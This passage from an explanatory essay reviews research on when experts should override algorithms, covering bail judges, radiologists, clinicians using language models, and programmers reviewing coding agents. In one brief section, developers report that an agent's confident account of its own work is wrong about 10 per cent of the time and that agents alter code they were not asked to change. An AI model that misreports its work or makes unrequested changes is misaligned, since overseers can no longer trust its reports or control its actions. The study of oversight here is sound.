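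If leaving a wrong answer in place is *c* times as bad as spoiling a right one, the limit becomes *c* × *s* × *e* / (1 − *e*). Suppose the rural clinic's model rates 1,000 patients as low risk, and ten of them are seriously ill. The doctor keeps four of the ten for observation, along with about 30 (3 per cent) of the other 990. If sending home a seriously ill patient is ten times as bad as keeping a healthy one, the limit is about 4 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent, so her overrides are worthwhile.

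When she dismisses a warning, by contrast, a mistaken override does more harm than a mistaken acceptance. If 5 per cent of the warnings are false and missing a true one is ten times as bad as acting on a false one, she can dismiss only about 0.2 per cent of the true warnings before her overrides do more harm than good. Warnings about rare events are often mostly false, and if 90 per cent of them are, the limit rises to 36 per cent. A hospital therefore has to work out the limit separately for each kind of output.

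### Measuring overrides in bail court

To apply the rule, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. They can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to evaluate bail judges' overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The study covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. By law, its bail judges should release most defendants before trial and consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence. A simple tool scores these risks from facts such as age, criminal record and charges, then recommends release or detention. Judges can override it for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released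 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

A judge might do this only because she is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers. Even among defendants released against the tool's advice, fewer than a third went on to commit misconduct, so someone who considered both kinds of mistake equally bad would release almost everyone. How much misconduct justifies keeping another person in jail is a question of values. Angelova and colleagues avoided this question by comparing each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct if the court had instead released the 85 with the lowest risk scores.

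The estimate took three steps:

1. Judges worked in rotation, so chance largely determined which judge dealt with a defendant arrested at a given time and place. Differences between judges' results therefore reflect their decisions more than the defendants they happened to see.
2. The researchers took all defendants at or below a certain risk score. A judge who released every one of them would reveal the group's true misconduct rate. Some judges came close, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to 100 per cent. This gave 13.8 per cent for defendants the tool would have released and 14.7 per cent for all defendants.
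3. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave the tool's expected misconduct rate at each release rate, and compared every judge with it.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been had the tool chosen whom to release at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though the margin of error for that figure is wide, from about 41 to 97 per cent.

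These results describe each judge's decisions as a whole, so a judge who did worse than the tool may still have corrected many of its errors, like the reviewer who fixed 20 cases and introduced errors in 28 others.

Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, which is higher than the estimated rate for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could therefore have achieved a lower rate by releasing everyone. The number who committed misconduct would probably still have risen, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to do so.

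The results depend on random assignment and on extending the line correctly. Without either, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be from 0 to 98 per cent. A more cautious version of the method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still put the share at 87 per cent or more. Luck is unlikely to explain the results, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise).

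### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. The data were too noisy to identify all of them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the tool with all the other judges. On average, the first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the tool's, and the second group's was 1.5 points lower.

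The better judges did not override the tool less often than the others, and they had no more years of experience. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered, and judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups used the tool's own inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers used a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, and the two sets of predicted decisions would have led to almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges' real decisions had better results than their predicted ones, and the weaker judges' had worse results. The groups therefore seem to have differed in how they used information outside the tool.

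The weaker judges focused on poor cues. They were much less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither strongly indicated risk. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race, while the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

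The better judges also set cash bail less often and required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems more often. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, some of these judges' advantage may come from those conditions rather than from better predictions.

A single vivid case could also distort decisions. After a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the judge's release rate fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before recovering. The case was weak evidence about those later defendants. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. The researchers found no matching fall in the misconduct rate. The weaker judges accounted for the drop in releases, and the better judges' release rate barely changed, but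 the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Judges in bail court have little chance to develop the kind of skill that Klein studied. They usually decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, with the defendant on video. If a defendant is arrested again, a different judge usually handles the new case, so the first judge gets little feedback. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often overrides would fail among ward nurses, who get much quicker feedback.

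### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also make bad overrides by counting good evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of patients who have the disease and 1 per cent of those who do not. A patient flagged once has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If the doctor and the system rely on separate evidence, a second flag raises that chance to 83 per cent.

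Now suppose the doctor and the system are responding to the same shadow on an X-ray, and always flag the same patients. The second flag adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5 per cent. If the system recommends another test and the doctor takes its flag as independent support for her own suspicion, she may override the recommendation and start treating a patient who is probably healthy. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Danish nurses risk making it when they adjust an early warning score for a sign that the score already includes.

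Amin and colleagues work out when this mistake cancels the benefit of having an AI system. In their model, a person and a system both estimate an unknown quantity, each by averaging a set of clues. The strength of their information, τ, is its precision, or one divided by the variance of its error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. She knows how reliable each source is but treats them as separate. Her average squared error is then

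1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ_H is the strength of her information, τ_A is the strength of the system's, and τ_0 is the strength of what everyone knew beforehand. The first term is her error when her information and the system's don't overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds. The table sets τ_0 and τ_H to 1 and assumes she already has two-thirds of the system's clues.

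| Strength of the system | Error of person alone | Error of system alone | Error of person who double counts | Error with perfect combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak system makes her estimates slightly worse. When the system is as strong as she is, the two together do better than either alone, even though she double counts. Once the system is clearly stronger, it does better without her. If the overlap were less than half, access to the system would always improve her estimates, although a strong enough system would still do better alone.

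The last column shows that someone who allowed for the overlap would always improve on the system, if only slightly. Amin and colleagues' conclusion that a sufficiently capable system should eventually work alone therefore depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they leave measuring the overlap in real occupations to future research. Their model also assumes that a person working alone weighs her clues perfectly, which Grove and Meehl's comparisons give good reason to doubt.

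*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports experimental evidence of the same mistake in radiology. The researchers tested professional radiologists with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without patient information that the system lacked, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. According to Digital Health Insights, they recruited 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam and used CheXpert, a system trained on nearly 225,000 chest X-rays.

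The information about the patient improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which makes them too ready to override the system. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which makes them too confident when the predictions match their own judgment. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the system, and only rarely to a radiologist who uses the system.

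The radiologists benefited from information the system did not have. A hospital that measured only the effect of giving them AI predictions would see no improvement on average and might wrongly conclude that the radiologists had nothing to add.

### Where local information paid

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at an American chain of car parts shops. An algorithm managed the stock, and allowing people to adjust the sales forecasts it used raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average.

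The gains were largest for products with high profit margins, products with little sales history, and products from large suppliers. The first two results fit the break-even rule. A high margin makes running out of stock more expensive, which raises *c*, and a forecast based on little history is more likely to be wrong, which raises *e*. The staff changed only an input and left the algorithm to calculate how much to order, so any weakness they had in that calculation did no harm.

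Balakrishnan and colleagues studied why people with useful private information still make forecasts worse. In three experiments on predicting demand, participants tended to take a fixed average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas in each of two weeks, and the manager expects 140 both times. In the first week she has only a hunch, and demand is 100. In the second she knows about an outdoor concert next door, and demand is 140. If she averages the two forecasts and orders 120 each week, she will have 20 too many in the first week and 20 too few in the second.

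She should follow the algorithm in the first week and her own forecast in the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people came closer to doing this when they knew which inputs the algorithm used. This knowledge should also help with correlation neglect, since a person can allow for shared evidence only if she knows what is shared.

Wang and colleagues also found a positive result in lending, in a field experiment where loan officers worked with an algorithm in four arrangements. In all four, the officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The benefit was greater when officers overrode the algorithm because they had noticed inconsistencies in its output. A colleague can check such an inconsistency, as with Meehl's broken leg.

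Results in hiring were less favourable. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode test-based recommendations ended up with worse employees. The car parts and lending results come from editors' short summaries, which do not include the number of individual adjustments that were mistakes. Adjustments could average a profit of nearly 5 per cent even if many were bad, as long as the good ones earned more than the bad ones lost.

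### Overrides with a different aim

An override that looks like a mistake may serve an aim that the model's target leaves out. A bail judge might release a mother because nobody else can look after her children, even though she is likely to miss a court date. If she misses it, her release will count as a bad prediction in the data, even if the judge expected her to miss it.

Angelova and colleagues looked for several such aims. To allow for judges who care much more about violent crime than missed court dates, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. Other judges might accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the tool, but the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones, so this trade-off does not explain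 the poor results. The researchers also compared groups by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool.

These checks work only for aims that can be inferred from the records. A judge who gives special consideration to parents could still look inaccurate if the data do not show who has children. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge would be failing at her legal task but might still predict misconduct well. The reaction to an unrelated violent crime is harder to defend as a deliberate aim, since someone else's arrest does not change how much a defendant's family needs him.

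A judge may also want to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge may expect less criticism for releasing someone who later commits a crime if the tool recommended release. Her decision to follow or override the tool would then not reliably show what she believed about the defendant.

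Some practitioners override a model to prevent what it predicts. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers in Georgia who could supervise a person more or less closely than an algorithm recommended. They examined 8,352 people whose risk scores were near a boundary between supervision levels. Officers chose closer supervision than recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. Within three years, police had arrested 55 per cent of those supervised more closely, 63 per cent of those supervised less closely, and 62 per cent of those whose officers followed the algorithm.

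These groups differed in other ways, so Assamidanov and Powell also compared officers who had been assigned people at random. They concluded that overrides towards closer supervision reduced reoffending, while those towards lighter supervision had no significant effect. The officers may have recognised who needed more attention, or closer supervision might have reduced reoffending just as much among people chosen at random, in which case the officers' judgment added nothing. To find out, researchers would need to give some people closer supervision at random and compare the benefit with that for people the officers had chosen.

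## Why do experts miss AI errors they have the knowledge to catch?

Many of the bail judges overrode a tool too often or for poor reasons. People also leave wrong outputs in place when they know enough to correct them. Suppose the rural clinic's model rates a man as low risk, and the doctor sends him home with a serious infection. She may not have examined him closely because his score was low. She may have noticed his clammy skin but taken the low score as a sign that it was harmless. Or she may have thought the score was wrong but sent him home anyway, because the district hospital argues about every patient with a low score. In all three cases, the clinic's records would show only that she agreed with the model. To tell these failures apart, researchers deliberately give people wrong outputs and watch what they do.

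### Never looking

Experts might start to check less because checking takes time and usually finds nothing. If a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who never misses an error will still spend more than eight hours checking for every one she finds.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software from a user's description. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, one of whom said they checked a system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. They then gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 other people: 6 beginners, 23 intermediate programmers and 7 advanced programmers.

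In each set of three tasks, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The program with a silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before finishing. The program with a visible failure failed these checks, and a comment explained why. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

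In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but it had a silent defect: it ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the program would give a balance of $50 instead of zero. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a silent defect for which the researchers had results.

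| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 tasks. In 34 of these, they never produced any evidence of the defect. They had made some check beyond the compulsory ones in 28 of those 34, so most were checking in the wrong place. Some just asked the agent to check its own work.

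Participants seldom realised they had failed. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks they failed and 10.8 minutes on those they got right. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that looking longer would have been enough.

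Many participants probably had the knowledge they needed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed. Seeing those results can't have taught them much programming, but it gave them a reason to be suspicious. They still made extra checks in just over nine out of ten tasks, about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted. Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

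Visible failures may have a similar effect, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct program in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive. The second figure comes from only six people, and success rates across tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, although the difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty.

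Experts can also assume that nothing is wrong when an AI system flags nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers (about ten) without AI, but only 39 per cent (between five and six) with it. The readers had the skill to find more of these cancers, since they had already done so without AI.

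Eye tracking offers some evidence that readers searched less with AI. On images where the program had missed a cancer, their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The difference is only about 6 per cent, and an average for the whole image cannot show whether anyone looked at the tumour. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds when the program marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. Readers may have based how long they searched on the number of marks, though images with many marks may also be harder to read.

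The readers also raised fewer false alarms with AI, even about healthy women whose images the program had wrongly marked. They cleared 39 per cent of these women with AI, compared with 21 per cent without it. They may just have become less willing to call anyone back for more tests, which would reduce both false alarms and the number of cancers found. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so the study cannot separate the effect of the program from the effect of seeing the same images again.

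### Looking and being persuaded

A person can also look at the evidence and still accept the system's interpretation of it. Many shadows on a mammogram are ambiguous, so it is sensible to give some weight to a program that is usually right. But it is a mistake to let the program's answer outweigh clear evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

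| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they combine the harm from wrong ratings with the help from correct ones. To measure the harm alone, researchers would also need the radiologists' ratings of the same images without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to a real product. A more recent experiment in Milan found a smaller effect. Radiologists there followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

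In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured how well clinicians diagnosed patients without AI, using written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Physician's Weekly reports that 457 clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. Each clinician saw nine cases, including two without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased.

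*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) found that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73.0 to 61.7 per cent. Some clinicians also saw an explanation of which features the model had used. One biased model, for example, relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The explanations pointed directly to such features but did not help clinicians recover, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Their accuracy with an explanation was 63.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

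Written explanations may work better than highlighted images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that physicians could identify and correct more of a language model's mistakes when the model gave its reasoning for a diagnosis. A doctor can compare written reasoning with the case step by step, whereas a highlighted patch of bone shows only where the model found its signal, and she has to work out for herself that this undermines the diagnosis.

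Even so, doctors often accept wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. All had completed a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free recommendations or a set that included some deliberate errors. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, these errors were subtle but clinically important, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. The group that received errors scored about 14 percentage points lower.

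A 2026 trial suggests that doctors can catch more of these errors when they know which advice to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with similar training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Doctors who also saw a rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The rating did not include the right diagnosis, so at least some of the improvement must have come from knowledge the doctors already had.

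### Noticing without acting

In the programming experiment, participants recognised a silent defect in 30 tasks through checks aimed at the requirements. They did not fix it in four of these tasks, though some may have tried and failed. Experiments are a poor way to study people who notice an error and let it pass, because participants can usually change an answer without asking anyone or causing trouble.

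Workplaces often make it harder to act on a doubt. Allegheny County's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report, and some nurses keep their worry to themselves because they expect a doctor to dismiss it. With software agents, the person who objects usually has to do more work.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents in their jobs. One said that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when corrected, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Others said they had to review all the code again after each repair, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. Because correcting an agent can take this much work, a developer who notices something slightly odd has good reason to hope that it doesn't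 matter. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how often developers let such things pass.

Most of the 17 developers had at least seven years' programming experience, but 12 of them worked for Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks, which are easier to check than the long ones newer agents can attempt.

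### Does experience protect people?

Experience helps in some of these experiments, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels. On some of the scans, an AI program had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers considered these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the most experienced.

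*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, found a similar difference among doctors training in radiology. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases. Advanced trainees, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with good ones. Even when the model was right, early-stage trainees assigned the correct BI-RADS category to only 44 per cent of malignant cases, so some of their errors came from a lack of skill rather than from the model.

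But the British screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers with AI, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment got fewer than half the images right when the AI rating was wrong. The kind of error may explain the difference. An expert can examine and reject a harmless spot that a program marks, but she has to find an unmarked problem without a prompt. Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were also much more likely than very experienced ones to follow ratings that were too high. The simulation fits this explanation less well because its advanced trainees' performance held steady on cancers too.

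Knowing the subject seems to protect people more than knowing the tool. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent. How much they had used AI agents made no detectable difference. The doctors in the 2025 trial had been trained specifically to evaluate a language model's answers, and errors still lowered their scores. Both experiments were small, and the programming experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

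### When wrong answers look as good as right ones

Experts often use small irregularities to decide where to look closely. A clumsy sentence in a report or an odd variable name in a program may be harmless, but people who misunderstand a task tend to leave signs like these, and an experienced reviewer slows down on seeing one. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so their mistakes may come without these signs, and the reviewer may not slow down to check.

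Suppose a senior doctor reviews 100 summaries written by junior colleagues, and 20 contain a serious mistake. Of those 20, 12 look odd in some way, and so do 8 of the other 80. If she checks only the 20 summaries that look odd, she will find 12 mistakes. Now suppose a language model writes the 100 summaries and makes only 10 serious mistakes, but the summaries with mistakes look no odder than the rest. If she checks 20 summaries, she can expect to find two mistakes. She misses eight mistakes in both cases, even though the model makes half as many. She is as skilled at reading summaries closely as before, but how a summary looks no longer helps her choose which ones to check.

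Some of a model's mistakes do leave surface signs, so the example is too pessimistic in assuming that none do. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed became more careful after discovering that a model had cited an article that does not exist. *Augmentation or erosion?* also calls it plausible that fluent writing makes people more likely to accept errors, but the studies the review identified had not tested this directly. To do so, researchers would need to give people the same wrong advice in polished and in awkward language.

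Software developers have replaced the missing signs with others that are easy to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four common shortcuts:

- Developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over summaries, function names or the agent's stated reasoning for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

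Each shortcut saves time, and some developers were aware of the limits. Several said that a passing result is only as good as the tests, and one read and approved every line. But the silent defects in the programming experiment were the kind that pass the available tests. An agent's account of its own work can also be wrong. One developer estimated that this happened about 10 per cent of the time, and said the agent's confident tone made it hard to tell when.

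Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is the riskiest of these habits, because the developer has the least knowledge to catch a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If both agents had learned from similar material, they could easily make the same mistake, so treating their agreement as extra evidence is a version of the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe.

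When an agent writes the code, developers also don't have the knowledge they would have gained by writing it themselves, such as what the alternatives were and which parts were worrying. One developer spent a long time working through the agent's code just to find out how to change a font size.

### What short test cases leave out

The experiments use written cases, which contain only what the researchers put into them. A doctor reading one cannot see that the patient looks ill and does not know which well he drinks from. The experiments therefore test whether people use general professional knowledge to correct a wrong output, and leave out most of the local knowledge that might have alerted them. Allegheny County's call workers, by contrast, could hear the caller and open the family's file, and they did screen in many families whose scores were falsely low.

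Experts at work may therefore catch more errors than these experiments suggest, because a low score is harder to accept when the patient is in front of them, struggling to breathe. But they might also catch fewer. In the 2023 mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the ratings after the first ten were wrong, and half of the recommendations in the 2026 trial contained errors. People who see an error once a month have less reason to stay alert. They may also be tired or in a hurry, and nobody tells them afterwards which outputs were wrong.

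Participants know they are in an experiment, which can make them more or less careful. One programmer suspected a trap after seeing the first round's results and checked more thoroughly. Another put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The experiments are good evidence that skilled people can miss errors they are able to catch, but the percentages they report are not estimates of how often this happens on a ward or in an office.

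### How reliance can wear knowledge away

An expert who works with a system for years may also lose the knowledge she needs to catch its errors. Kahneman and Klein include practice and feedback among their conditions for reliable intuition. The expert gets less practice if the system does most of the searching and she only confirms the results. Her feedback also becomes less useful. A radiologist who commits to an answer before seeing the biopsy result learns whether she was right. If she sees the program's answer first and accepts it, she learns from the biopsy whether the program was right, but not what she would have concluded on her own.

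Doctors may also draw the wrong lesson from the outcomes they do see. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI system's classification of patients over their own evidence. In one, the treatment had no effect.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI program to help find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a fall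 of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than the program may have caused the fall. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI over the same six months. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also became much busier. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without a program.

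Even if the program was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the program to point something out and searched less intently when it was off. They might recover quickly from such a change of habit. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from a changed habit by following the same doctors after they stopped using the program, and by repeating the study at centres where the number of patients stayed constant.

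Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. A trainee who has always worked with a program has no unaided skill to fall back on, and researchers can't compare her performance before and after its introduction. Lovett cites a 2024 experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which people did better on a skill-building task with AI help, but no better once they worked without it. Evidence about young doctors is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, warns that trainees who use language models as answer machines may become worse at listing possible diagnoses themselves. It also cites opinion papers and surveys warning that less experienced learners may accept answers too early.

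In his main argument, Lovett compares a whole profession's supply of experts to a common pasture that each herder has an incentive to overgraze. An accounting firm that stops hiring trainees and gives their work to an AI system keeps all the savings, and it can still hire experienced accountants whom other firms have trained. If every firm does the same, in twenty years few people will know enough to check the system's work. No firm intends this, and none can prevent it alone, since a firm that keeps training people bears the cost and may then lose them to competitors. The shortage would be slow to appear, because today's experts can keep checking outputs until they retire.

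Lovett predicts this but does not claim that it has already happened. Employers have reduced entry-level hiring in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, which fits his account but does not show that the remaining newcomers will become worse experts. He does call the gap between what people can do with and without AI "empirically established", partly because of the Polish study. That is a strong claim to base even partly on a before-and-after comparison whose result has so many possible explanations.

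His argument applies only where beginners learn by doing work that AI can take over, and where formal education cannot easily replace that experience. He expects nursing to be less vulnerable because nurses learn largely through physical contact with patients. A student nurse will still see how a recovering man lies in bed, even if a program calculates his score. Junior programmers and analysts have less of this protection because they do nearly all their work on a computer. The argument also assumes that AI systems will keep needing people to check them. If AI systems become reliable enough to work alone, a shortage of qualified checkers will do less harm.

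## How should oversight be designed to use what practitioners know?

Allegheny County's call workers probably limited the damage from a broken tool because they could hear the caller and open the family's records. Someone who received only the score would have had nothing to compare it with. Whether practitioners can use their knowledge to correct a system therefore depends partly on earlier decisions by their organisation, such as what information they can see and who hears about their doubts.

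### Access to the case itself

Some clinicians now work from AI-drafted text, and its omissions can be hard to notice. Suppose a patient mentions that he stopped taking his heart tablets a week ago, and an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and writes the note, leaves this out. The doctor who was in the room may remember it, but a colleague who reads only the note sees a fluent and apparently complete account. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on these programs, warns that clinicians may have to answer for notes they did not fully produce, even though omissions and changes of emphasis are not always easy to see.

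*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI tools for digestive diseases, counts human oversight as meaningful only if the clinician can inspect the underlying clinical information. If an AI summary takes one minute to read and the full record takes ten, a doctor with 60 patients would need ten hours to read every record, but only one hour to read six chosen at random. She would miss most individual omissions, but after a few weeks she would have a fair idea of how often the summaries leave out something important.

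People who see the full case also see poor cues, such as the missing telephone numbers that misled the weaker bail judges. The Allegheny evidence comes from real work, but all the call workers had the same access, so we can't tell from it how much worse they would have done with the score alone.

### Recording a judgment before the score appears

A clinic can ask the doctor to enter her own estimate of a patient's risk before it shows her the model's. This records disagreements that would otherwise be lost. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, when readers worked without the program, they typically found more of the cancers it had missed. A screening unit that had kept the unaided readings could have rechecked several cancers that its readers later missed.

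Six weeks separated the two readings, so the experiment does not show what happens when a program's marks appear seconds after the reader has answered. She might then change her answer. The software should therefore save her first judgment even if she revises it. Researchers could then run a test such as ExpertTest on judgments the program had not influenced. The reader would also keep some of the practice and feedback she loses when she only confirms a program's results.

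At 20 seconds a patient, recording a first judgment would take half an hour for every 90 patients. The Mayo Clinic nurses returned nearly all of their worry scores, so staff can keep up such a routine on a busy ward, at least during a study, but those nurses had no AI score to compare with their own. People may also defend an answer once they have committed to it, which could lead to more bad overrides. A clinic could limit both problems by asking for a first judgment in one in five cases, chosen at random.

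### Prompts about what the model cannot see

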